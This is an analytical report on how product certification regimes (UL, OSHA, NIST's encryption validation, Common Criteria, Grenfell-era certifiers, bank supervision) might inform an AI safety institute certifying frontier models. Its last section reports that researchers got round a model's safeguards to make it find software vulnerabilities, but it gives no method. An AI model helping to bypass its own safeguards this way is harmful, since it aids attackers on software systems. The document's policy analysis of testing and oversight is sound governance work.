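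OSHA's policy presumes that a laboratory is under improper pressure if a manufacturer, a vendor, a major user or a major owner of one of these holds more than 2% of it. When OSHA reached its preliminary finding on the laboratory Curtis-Straus in 2011, Wendel held about 58% of it through other companies. OSHA feared that Wendel could push the laboratory to approve products from Wendel's own companies or reject those of their competitors. Curtis-Straus replied that Wendel did not manage its daily work, but this did not persuade OSHA, because a majority owner can replace a company's leadership or sell the company.

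The agency proposed to refuse renewal. One reason it gave was that it lacked the resources and expertise to keep track of Wendel's many businesses. Wendel sold its last shares in Legrand in 2013, but it had stakes in other manufacturers and could buy more.

In April 2014 OSHA renewed the recognition anyway, with conditions. Curtis-Straus had to pay an outside contractor to watch for links between its clients and Wendel, keep its internal safeguards, and share no board members with Wendel or Bureau Veritas. OSHA still found that the laboratory was not free of commercial pressure. The original recognition was due to expire in May 2005, but a laboratory that applies for renewal in time keeps its status until OSHA decides. Curtis-Straus could therefore keep certifying for almost nine years while OSHA considered whether it was independent enough.

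OSHA's strict rule thus became a negotiated settlement in which the laboratory pays its own monitor. The weak point was OSHA's capacity to check. An AI certifier could raise the same problem if its investors also held shares in AI developers, and those holdings might change faster than a small public office could track them.

UL's testing business became a for-profit company in 2012, and since June 2022 UL has consisted of three organisations. UL Research Institutes, which does scientific research, and UL Standards & Engagement, which writes standards, are non-profits. UL Solutions tests and certifies products and advises companies, and its shares have traded on the New York Stock Exchange since April 2024.

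This formally separates the people who write standards from those who sell tests, but the standards writer still had a financial interest in the testing company's success. UL Standards & Engagement sold the shares offered when UL Solutions went public, and it kept control through shares with extra votes. The two non-profits have also had close ties. Brady's article lists Brady as both president of UL Research Institutes and chair of the board at UL Standards & Engagement.

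A non-profit with voting control can protect the testing company from shareholders who want quicker profits, but the company still has an interest in keeping clients. UL Solutions (2024) sells consultancy as well as certification and says it has processes for managing conflicts of interest. For some medical-device services, including its work as a notified body, it does not offer consultancy to the same customers. The AI Act's limits on consultancy by notified bodies are broader.

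### The Cyber Trust Mark

The most recent attempt to build a national mark around UL was the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary cybersecurity label for internet-connected consumer products such as smart speakers and baby monitors. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted its framework in March 2024.

Under the scheme, an accredited laboratory tests the product, and the manufacturer then applies to a label administrator, a private certifier that decides whether the product may carry the mark. A lead administrator recommends technical standards and testing procedures to the FCC, which makes the final decision. The FCC chose UL Solutions as lead administrator on 4 December 2024 and also made it a label administrator, according to *FCC Announces Administrators for IoT Cybersecurity Labeling Program* (2024).

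UL delivered its recommendations in June 2025. That same month it emerged that Brendan Carr, the FCC chairman appointed by President Trump, had ordered a national security inquiry into UL and other administrators. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reported that the concerns were UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China, and that the FCC paused the programme. Anne Neuberger, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Biden, answered that the FCC could simply require UL to test the products outside China. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, also thought the risk was manageable.

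UL resigned as lead administrator on 19 December 2025. Its letter said it had laid many of the role's foundations and mentioned "other considerations". Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the inquiry had influenced the decision. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* attributed the withdrawal partly to Carr's concerns.

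In April 2026 the FCC replaced UL as lead administrator with the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected devices. The FCC does not pay ioXt, and the label administrators share its costs as lead administrator under the terms in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). Two more administrators received conditional approval in August, but no administrator can certify products until it is accredited for the programme.

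On 27 October the FCC asked for comments by 23 December 2026 on how to run the Cyber Trust Mark scheme. One proposal would make manufacturers renew their certification every three years, and the FCC is considering more frequent checks for products such as baby monitors and home security cameras, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The commissioner in charge hopes labels will appear on products in 2027, four years after the scheme was announced.

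The objections to UL concerned its links to China, and nobody publicly showed that its tests were poor. OSHA's rules guard against manufacturers' influence over a laboratory, whereas Carr worried about a foreign government's influence. An AI certifier would probably face both concerns, since an examiner with access to an unreleased model could learn things that other governments would like to know.

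The mark's commercial value is also uncertain. The FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits under state law, and Wiley warns manufacturers to weigh the marketing advantage against the legal risk of making security claims. No workplace rule or building code requires the label, so its value will depend on whether shoppers and retailers care about it.

### Would UL's model work for frontier AI?

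UL has written an influential standard for AI, UL 4600, which was first published in 2020 and covers autonomous products, chiefly self-driving vehicles. It requires the developer to present a safety case rather than reach a pass mark on a test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in the conditions where it will operate. An assessor then looks for gaps in the argument.

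A newer scheme tries to recreate UL's original link with insurance. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, introduced AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. The company's plan combines the standard with an outside audit against it and insurance for the agent's failures. If the insurer has to pay when a certified agent leaks a customer's data, it has a reason to object to a weak audit. The scheme is meant for agents that businesses buy and does not test whether a frontier model is safe to release.

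UL's success with electrical goods owed a lot to mass production. A factory makes thousands of nearly identical kettles, so one sample can stand for all of them if inspectors keep checking the factory's output. AI is easier to certify in one respect, because copies of a model are exact and a certifier could confirm electronically that a developer is running the version it tested. But the same model may behave differently when a customer gives it new instructions or tools, and developers replace their models within months, which gives the certifier less time to learn from each one.

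Electrical hazards were fairly well understood. Engineers could measure heat and leaking current, and a safe limit for one manufacturer's wire was useful for another's. Frontier models have no agreed limits of this kind.

Merrill didn't start with complete knowledge either. Alternating current was new in 1893, and his laboratory learned by testing. So a lack of settled standards is no reason to dismiss an AI certifier at the outset. The bigger difference between electrical equipment and AI is how insurers and engineers could learn from failure. Fires were frequent, and most were small enough for an insurer to pay for. Each claim added evidence about which equipment was dangerous.

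Insurers may be able to build similar records for the everyday mistakes of AI agents, such as a wrong refund or a leaked file. They have no such records for catastrophes caused by frontier models, and they can't wait for several to happen before setting a price. An insurer's loss is also capped at the policy limit, so its premiums and audits will not reflect the full danger of a disaster that costs a hundred times that amount.

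## How have government bodies fared as certifiers?

UL is a private organisation, whereas an AI safety institute would issue certificates as a state body. Several government technical bodies already certify products, mostly in computer security. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, and a Canadian partner have certified encryption products since 1995. National cyber agencies, including those of Germany and France, certify a wider range of security products. In Britain, the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire recommended that a regulator take over certifying construction products, but the government declined.

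### NIST and encryption products

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use products that meet FIPS 140, a federal standard. It covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys, and it defines four levels of security. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, decides which modules meet the standard.

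NIST can't fine a vendor whose cryptographic module fails validation, but its decisions matter because federal buyers have to follow them. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as equivalent to unprotected plain text.

A vendor starts by hiring a private laboratory, accredited by NIST, to test its module. At this stage the CMVP has no detailed information about the module and doesn't know when a report will arrive, according to NIST's *IUT List*, a public register of modules under test. Once the laboratory submits its report, the module joins a second register, NIST's *Modules In Process List*, and waits in the queue until the laboratory has paid a fee and a reviewer is free. Reviewers then read the report, usually without retesting the module, and send questions to the laboratory, which answers them with the vendor's help. If the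 answers are satisfactory, the two governments issue a certificate, normally for five years.

Most of the time it takes to certify a module is spent waiting. The sec-certs project tracks modules through the public registers. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel networking module and its entry for a security component made by Amazon Web Services (AWS) show how long each stage took. Both products were certified in mid-2026.

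| Stage, after the laboratory's report | Intel module | AWS module |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 250 days | 329 days |
| Under review | 50 days | 25 days |
| Laboratory answers comments | 40 days | 9 days |
| CMVP considers the answers | 1 day | 14 days |
| Total | 341 days | 377 days |

These figures leave out the laboratory's own testing and the vendor's preparation. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the whole process at 18 to 30 months and the cost at more than $200,000, including fees, laboratory work and consultants. It puts the queue at close to two years, much longer than the wait for either module.

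The CMVP is short of government reviewers. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules with the program in September 2025 and estimated that it had about 15 staff. It had issued seven certificates in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years, so the pace must have picked up for the Intel and AWS modules to finish when they did. Fees didn't guarantee enough staff. That autumn's government shutdown added a complication, because reviewers could keep working as essential staff but the administrators who handled the fees could not.

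The CMVP was warning of a significant backlog in September 2020. In February 2024 it decided to issue provisional certificates to modules that had been waiting since before January 2024, as Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* describes. These certificates lasted two years instead of five. According to the testing laboratory atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, reviewers examined the modules less rigorously and the certificates offered less assurance. The laboratory thought the queue had much improved, whereas Lawlor says the measure did not significantly shorten waiting times.

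Lawlor also reports that the programme later aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026. It planned to do this by reviewing fewer aspects of simpler modules. The programme missed the first target by a wide margin for the AWS module, which was still waiting for a reviewer in April 2026. Archer (2026), writing for the vendor SafeLogic in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, said the programme had continued to work on the backlog over the previous year.

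### Patches, a new standard and automation

Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* points out that a certificate covers an exact version of the software or firmware, not a whole product family. If a vendor repairs a security hole, the repaired version needs new approval. Until then, a federal agency can run either the certified version with a known hole or the repaired version, which the rules treat as providing no protection. The CMVP has a faster procedure for repairs to publicly known vulnerabilities, but a laboratory still has to submit the change. In 2025 FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, loosened its rules to let providers install such repairs before the new certificate arrives.

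Replacing the standard has been slow too. NIST approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019 to replace FIPS 140-2, which dated from 2001. Under the timetable in NIST (2019), the CMVP was to start accepting modules under the new standard in September 2020 and stop accepting new ones under the old standard in April 2022. Every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate was to move to a "historical" list on 22 September 2026, although an archived NIST page gives the date as 21 September. Agencies may buy modules with active certificates for new systems. If a certificate is historical, an agency already using the module must decide for itself whether keeping it is an acceptable risk.

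Vendors knew the deadline years ahead, but waiting in the CMVP's queue took up much of the time they had to meet it. Two years after reviews began, when Corsec wrote about the 2024 decision, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard.

NIST has automated the checks that have definite answers. To test an encryption algorithm, its server sends inputs to the vendor's product and compares the results with the correct ones. A newer project aims to automate similar checks for the rest of the module, with laboratories submitting evidence in a form that software can check. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* describes a working demonstration server and a series of status reports. Automation should remove clerical work, but people will still have to judge whether a module's design makes sense.

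Some evidence suggests that the testing is worthwhile. In the programme's early years, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in about half of the modules they examined. Vendors had to fix the flaws before getting a certificate.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The vendor largely decides what evaluators will check by writing a "security target", which lists the threats the product should resist and the functions meant to resist them. Many vendors base this on a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.

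The vendor pays a licensed private laboratory to do the evaluation. A national agency oversees the work, reviews the laboratory's reports and issues the certificate. This agency is ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, in France and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) in Germany, which is unrelated to the British certification group also called BSI.

The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators mainly check that the product's functions work as described. At EAL4, roughly the highest level that makes commercial sense for ordinary software, they also study the detailed design, look at source code and search for weaknesses. At EAL7, the developer must support the design with formal mathematical proofs.

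A higher level means evaluators examined the vendor's claims more thoroughly, but those claims may be modest. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 using a profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intentions. Evaluators could correctly find that it met the profile even if a buyer would be making a serious mistake by connecting it to the internet without further protection.

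About 30 countries belong to an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates, so a vendor doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each of them. Some members issue certificates and the others only accept them. The arrangement generally covers only evaluations up to EAL2, or those based on profiles that members have developed together. A smaller group of European countries agreed to recognise higher levels, particularly for smart cards, where their laboratories had long experience. Since February 2025 the EU has had its own certification scheme based on Common Criteria, and it is replacing the national schemes.

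Vendors have complained about the cost for decades. An evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and take a year or more, by which time the vendor may have released a new version. Critics also say that evaluators spend too much effort on documents. Vendors have to describe the product's design, development process and tests in a prescribed form, often after the engineers have finished, and a consultant may write much of it solely for the evaluation. Some of this paperwork helps evaluators understand the design and see where to look for weaknesses, but a company can become good at producing it without making its product more secure.

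Governments have tried several remedies. The American scheme, which the National Security Agency runs, replaced general assurance levels with profiles that specify tests for each type of product. In 2008 ANSSI introduced a simpler certificate, for which the laboratory evaluates the product within a fixed period, typically 25 working days, and spends much of that time attacking it. Germany later adopted a similar scheme. Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 but still accepts those from other countries.

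Even thorough evaluations have missed serious flaws. In 2017 researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated weak encryption keys. The chips' faulty software had passed evaluations under Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2. Estonia had to replace the keys on hundreds of thousands of identity cards. In 2024 Thomas Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, described another flaw in Infineon's chips that let someone with physical access and specialised equipment copy a secret key. Roche calculated that it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

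### Grenfell Tower and the private certifiers

The fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread quickly because panels on the outside walls had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) had certified the panels in January 2008. The government founded the BBA in 1966, but it had long been independent by 2008. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the manufacturer, Arconic, used the certificate to sell the panels in Britain until after the fire. In 2014 Arconic sent a copy to the contractor responsible for the tower's cladding.

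Builders could rivet the panels flat or have them folded into "cassettes" that hung on hidden rails, as at Grenfell. Arconic's own tests had shown that the cassettes performed far worse in a fire, and the inquiry found that the company concealed this. The inquiry also blamed the organisations that should have caught such behaviour. It found that the BBA had an "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers" and staff without enough technical expertise, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell*.

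The testing laboratory, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), had also failed. It belonged to the government until ministers privatised it in 1997. In 2014 it tested a wall system containing the kind of insulation later used on the tower. The manufacturer, Celotex, had placed fire-resisting boards at critical points so that the system would pass, and the inquiry found the BRE complicit.

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) was supposed to check these bodies. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Report Learnings for the TIC Sector* (2024), by the laboratory trade association BMTA, summarises the criticism. UKAS did not follow its own policy of watching a live test at the BRE every four years. It relied heavily on certifiers and laboratories to report their own weaknesses, and some flaws in its assessments persisted after the fire.

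In its final report, in September 2024, the inquiry attributed much of this to how certifiers make money. They sell a service that is partly regulation, and the pressure to win and keep customers can make them less rigorous. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report recommends nationalising product certification* quotes this reasoning and the inquiry's recommendation that a single construction regulator assess products and issue the certificates. The inquiry expected these certificates to become "pre-eminent in the market", which suggests that private ones could continue alongside them. It also wanted each certificate to include all supporting test results, and manufacturers to give the regulator a product's full testing history.

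### The government's reply

The UK government replied in February 2025 in its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response*. Ministers agreed to create a single regulator but would not let it test or certify products, because this "would create a new conflict of interest". Inside Housing's *Government to introduce new single construction regulator* explains that the body that tested a product would also oversee whether the testing was adequate. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that ministers made a similar argument in Parliament against a regulator setting rules and policing its own work.

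This worry is reasonable, because if the regulator certified a panel and later found it dangerous, officials would have to admit their own mistake before they could act against the manufacturer. They might be slower to act than if they had never approved the panel, and the manufacturer could defend itself by pointing to the certificate.

But the reply addresses only half of the inquiry's argument, because certifiers still depend on manufacturers for their income. The government plans to supervise them more closely, but Grenfell showed how supervision can fail. The government could also have set up a public certifier, separate from both the private certifiers and the regulator. That body would have made no enforcement decisions and would have had less reason to please manufacturers.

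Public ownership might not be enough to keep a certifier strict, though. The inquiry also criticised Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building inspectors, for approving another manufacturer's insulation in misleading terms. Council inspectors compete with private ones for work, and a public certifier that has to win customers may become lenient for the same reason as a private one.

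The government has since moved some way towards the inquiry's position. The housing ministry's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (MHCLG, 2026) proposes that every British certifier and testing laboratory for construction products hold a licence from the national regulator and have a legal duty to act in the public interest. The regulator could restrict or withdraw licences and would review UKAS's performance.

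The regulator could also certify products as a "backstop". If it had specific safety concerns about a product, manufacturers could not sell that product until the regulator had assessed it. MHCLG expects this to be rare. The government had rejected certification by the regulator because of the conflict of interest, but now proposes it for the products that most concern the government. Ministers apparently find the conflict tolerable when the danger is great enough.

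The white paper gives a practical reason for keeping private certifiers in most cases. Britain has too few laboratories and qualified staff, some compulsory assessments have no British provider, and regulators have to compete with private customers for testing time. If a regulator took over all certification now, its queue would probably be at least as bad as the CMVP's. The government therefore wants new public laboratories to do research and test products for enforcement.

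Parliament has not yet enacted any of these changes to certification. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists the recommendation on certification as accepted "in principle" and still in progress. After a government statement in July, Jessica Tresham, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, wrote that the single regulator was not expected before 2028. A response to the consultation on the UK government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* has since been published, but it does not change the law. In *Construction Products Reform White Paper published*, Gowling WLG expected that the public laboratories and the single regulator would need an act of Parliament in a future session.

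A bill on cladding reached Parliament in October 2026. It aims to speed up the repair of buildings that already have dangerous cladding, according to *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?* (Apps, 2026).

### Speed, quality and mixed roles

A private laboratory with too many clients can raise its prices and hire people, but a government office needs a budget and permission to recruit, even when it charges fees. An AI safety institute that reviewed laboratories' reports as the CMVP does would therefore need its reviewers in place before its certificate became compulsory. Otherwise, a wait like the AWS module's could last longer than an AI model stays in use. If the institute cleared the queue with lighter reviews, its certificates would mean less.

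The effect of state certification on quality is harder to judge. The evaluators of Infineon's chips missed subtle flaws that specialists eventually found, whereas the BBA neglected its own checks and gave way to clients. A government certifier that doesn't compete for business has less reason to neglect its checks or give way to clients, but it is no more likely to find subtle flaws unless it employs better experts. UK AISI has an advantage because its staff test models themselves and would know what a laboratory's report should contain. NIST and the cyber agencies mostly review other people's tests, but at least outside laboratories do the testing, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the checking of Boeing's aircraft to Boeing's own employees.

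Governments also differ over which jobs one body may combine. NIST publishes the encryption standard, accredits the laboratories and issues the certificates, which makes it awkward for NIST to admit that a laboratory it approved has done poor work. It leaves enforcement to the agencies that buy the products. The EU's AI Act separates designation from assessment, but the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 lets a national cyber agency issue certificates and supervise the certification system, provided it keeps the two activities strictly separate and independent.

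Separate teams can stop officials from reviewing their own decisions, but the teams still answer to the same head of agency, who may not want to announce that a product the agency certified was unsafe. Britain's planned public laboratories would mostly avoid this problem, because they would test products for the regulator and leave routine certification to others. UK AISI already does comparable testing of AI models, though without a regulator to act on its findings.

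## Which role could an AI safety institute take, and why keep enforcement elsewhere?

An AI safety institute could certify models or supervise their developers, but it could also test models for a regulator, decide which private certifiers may operate, or write the test methods that others use. These roles differ mainly in who judges a model and who can stop its release.

### Five roles and one model

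Suppose a company has finished Wren, an imaginary frontier model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and wants to release it in six weeks. The table shows a typical arrangement for each role the institute might take.

| Institute's role | Who tests Wren | Who decides | Who pays | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | The institute, or a laboratory it relies on | The institute, against a published standard | The developer, through fees | A regulator or court, if the law requires a certificate |
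| Reference laboratory | The institute | A regulator | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | The regulator |
| Accreditor or licensor | A private certifier | The private certifier | The developer pays the certifier, which pays the institute | A regulator or court |
| Author of test methods | The developer or an outside laboratory | Whoever the law or the buyer chooses | Taxpayers for the methods, the developer for the tests | A regulator, if there is one |
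| Supervisor | The developer, with checks by the institute | The institute | Developers, through a levy | The institute |

As a certifier, the institute would need a stated requirement, for example that Wren's safeguards withstand a specified kind of attack. If the law forbids release without a certificate, the institute's refusal blocks the release until the developer fixes the problem or wins an appeal. Without such a law, the developer can release Wren uncertified.

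As a reference laboratory, the institute would measure how well Wren attacks simulated networks and how easily testers bypass its safeguards, then give the results to a regulator. This role would require the least change from UK AISI, which lacks only a regulator to report to. The regulator would need enough technical staff to understand the results, though fewer than if it ran the tests itself.

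An accreditor or licensor never has to see Wren. A licensor goes further than an accreditor because it gives a certifier permission to operate and can revoke it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Wren's developer would then want a certificate even if no law required one. But a lax certifier could do a lot of damage, because victims of misuse would lose a claim against a developer that had been poorly checked.

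The institute could also limit itself to writing test methods. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways to develop them. An institute that does all the work itself can use classified information and stay independent of AI companies, but this is expensive. Hiring outside experts to work with its staff brings in specialised knowledge but takes more coordination. Grants to independent groups encourage experiments but give the institute less control over quality. AI companies have the most expertise and the best access to their own models, but they benefit from tests that make those models look good. Thurnherr and colleagues add that testers may need to know how a test was developed to interpret its results. If the institute only publishes its methods, others may therefore misread the results.

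In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills suggests a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors could read the developer's internal documents, interview its staff and observe meetings. They could delay Wren's release, require changes to it or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence.

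An institute can combine some of these roles, as UK AISI already does by writing test methods and running tests. Licensing private certifiers while competing with them for clients would be harder, and the EU forbids its notifying authorities from doing both.

### The case for keeping enforcement elsewhere

One argument for separation is that developers will tell more to a body that can't punish them. American aviation has tried this. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. But the FAA could also fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a year later NASA, which had no such powers, took over collecting the reports. Wren's developer might likewise be more willing to show a worrying result to testers who can't fine it.

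How far this works depends on what the institute does with the information. A careful developer will treat the institute and the regulator as one body if the institute passes everything on, but if it passes on nothing, it may know about a serious danger that the regulator doesn't. The law would therefore have to say which findings the institute must report. A certifier can also do great harm to a developer by refusing a compulsory certificate, so developers may be as guarded with it as with a regulator. Wills argues that supervision also encourages openness, because companies know that cooperation can lead to lighter oversight.

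Separating enforcement from certification also means that regulators don't have to judge their own earlier decisions. British ministers cited this conflict of interest over construction products. If criminals used a certified Wren to break into hospitals' computers, a separate regulator could act against the developer at once, although the certifier would still have to decide whether to withdraw its certificate.

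Keeping enforcement elsewhere would also protect the testers' time and candour. When a regulator fines a company, the company's lawyers may demand the notes behind the evidence and question the people who wrote them. If an institute handled enforcement, the few people it has who can test a model like Wren would lose weeks of work to each case. They might also start writing reports with a judge in mind and leave out useful but uncertain suspicions.

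Moving enforcement to another agency does not fully solve this problem, because a reference laboratory's results could be the main evidence in a case and its staff might be the first witnesses. Legal protection may matter more. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and cannot punish anyone, has such protection. Its investigators can testify about facts but not give expert opinions, and people suing for damages can't use the Board's conclusions as evidence.

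### What bank supervisors can do

Tarullo (2026) writes in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that banks have supervisors as well as rules mainly because banks are hard to understand from outside and parts of their business can grow very quickly. Tarullo, a law professor and former governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, explains that supervisors look for dangerous practices that no rule mentions.

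The agencies assign a permanent team to each of the larger banks. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight most important banks. Large banks send reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. Supervisors also meet managers regularly and ask how they became comfortable with particular decisions. Someone who has followed one bank for years can notice when the answers change.

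An AI supervisor could learn in the same way. According to the same essay, today's safety tests instead happen mostly around the release of new models, but the most serious future risks may arise earlier, when a company uses its best models for its own research. A certifier that first sees Wren six weeks before release would miss this period. Permanent teams are expensive, but by the essay's count only three to six American companies are at the frontier, and their fees could pay for the teams.

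Supervisors can also act on what they find. In the nineteenth century the federal banking supervisor could close a bank that broke the law but had few milder remedies. Closing a bank could cut off credit that local businesses needed, so officials sometimes let violations pass. In 1966 Congress let the agencies order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove the officials responsible, and in 1978 it added fines. A supervisor with similar powers could delay Wren's release as soon as it found that the safeguards failed, while an institute without those powers would first have to convince a regulator.

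Developers can also ignore a body that lacks powers, even if the law requires them to submit to its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. CAISI could not have blocked a model, and developers could have released it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have been effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to evaluate every release on time.

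But supervisors don't always use their powers in time. In spring 2023 regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank and two other large American banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors saw weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't make sure the bank fixed them quickly enough. Tarullo notes that supervision of the three banks had problems for several years, under agency leaders from both parties. He argues that supervision is prone to such failures even when those in charge believe in it.

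Tarullo also notes that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Supervisors can start work without a precise standard, which helps with AI, where standards barely exist. But without a standard, Congress and the public cannot easily tell whether supervisors are doing enough until a bank fails. Wills acknowledges other drawbacks, including arbitrary decisions, deference to well-paid industry experts, and the risk that hackers will target the secrets supervisors collect.

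### Which tests should a public body run itself?

Governments must also decide whether public officials or private firms should do the testing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to see how other industries divide the work. It counts tests, inspections and monitoring as audits. Eight of the regimes are American and cover aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

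Stein and colleagues rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors, using a rough indicator for each:

- uncertainty about the risks (the length of technical standards and the share still in development)
- possible harm to outsiders (mainly the UK's National Risk Register)
- public attention (the number of Google News results)
- market concentration (a standard index based on firms' market shares)
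- the cost of checking companies' claims (how invasive the tests are)
- the sensitivity of the information (official secrecy classifications)
- the rarity of the necessary skills (salaries)

A "critical" audit is one that scores high on uncertainty, harm to outsiders, cost of checking and sensitivity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were high. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

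From these cases Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure for AI:

1. Ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. Developers should choose their own auditors only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms have the advantage when there are many audits and little sensitive information.
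3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

For Wren, this means that public testers, or specialists they appoint, would do the most sensitive work, using access to some or all of the model's internal workings to look for dangerous abilities. Stein and colleagues call this grey-box and white-box testing. Private firms under public oversight could examine the company's management and most of its security. They could also run standard sets of questions through Wren's ordinary interface, a black-box test in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

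Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU. They based this partly on other regulators' staff, scaled to the revenue of the American generative AI industry, then $25 billion a year. This method gives 600 to 900 people based on aircraft safety, 100 to 200 based on medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity, although the last figure is scaled up from a real staff of about 40. Revenue is a doubtful guide, since a company can double its sales without releasing another model. Their separate task-based estimate is more relevant to a small institute. In that estimate, a single round of expert attacks on a high-risk model could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month.

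They call these figures rough approximations and warn that they did not measure how effective any of the nine regimes is. They assume that a regime works well when the auditor's strengths suit the industry's conditions. Their comparison therefore shows where governments have chosen to do the auditing themselves, and those choices may owe as much to politics and history as to good results. The average scores for AI are also very uncertain. On a scale from 1 to 3, they range from 1.7, not far above company accounts, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. The case for public testing depends on accepting the higher end of that range.

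Stein and colleagues also leave enforcement out of their analysis. Their findings support having an institute run the most sensitive tests, but don't show whether it should also be able to punish developers or stop a release.

### Hadfield's private verifiers and the Fable 5 dispute

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wants private organisations to do much more of the work. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies be required to buy oversight from private regulators licensed by governments. In a later version of the paper, Hadfield and Clark (2026) present this as a way around two problems: governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly, but if industry writes the technical standards, companies make choices about values that should belong to accountable public bodies.

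In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield explained why she would not simply pay CAISI to run the tests: "Because the tests don't exist yet". Experts can attack a model and learn a great deal, but they cannot say when they have tested enough to call it safe. A few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, do the strongest independent work and depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Hadfield expects a licensed market would attract investment and talent. Government would still decide how much risk is acceptable, as it would under the bill in Congress that her article supports.

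Stein and colleagues also start from the lack of settled tests, but they want public testers when risks are uncertain, because independence matters most when outsiders can't easily check the result. Hadfield wants many private testers, to invent better methods. Competition may produce those methods, but testers also compete for clients, and a developer may prefer a cheap test to a thorough one. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to letting developers choose their own auditors and would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment. Government could also fund new testing methods directly, through research grants or an institute's own laboratory.

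Hadfield's main example is a dispute over Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the model. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

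The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down.

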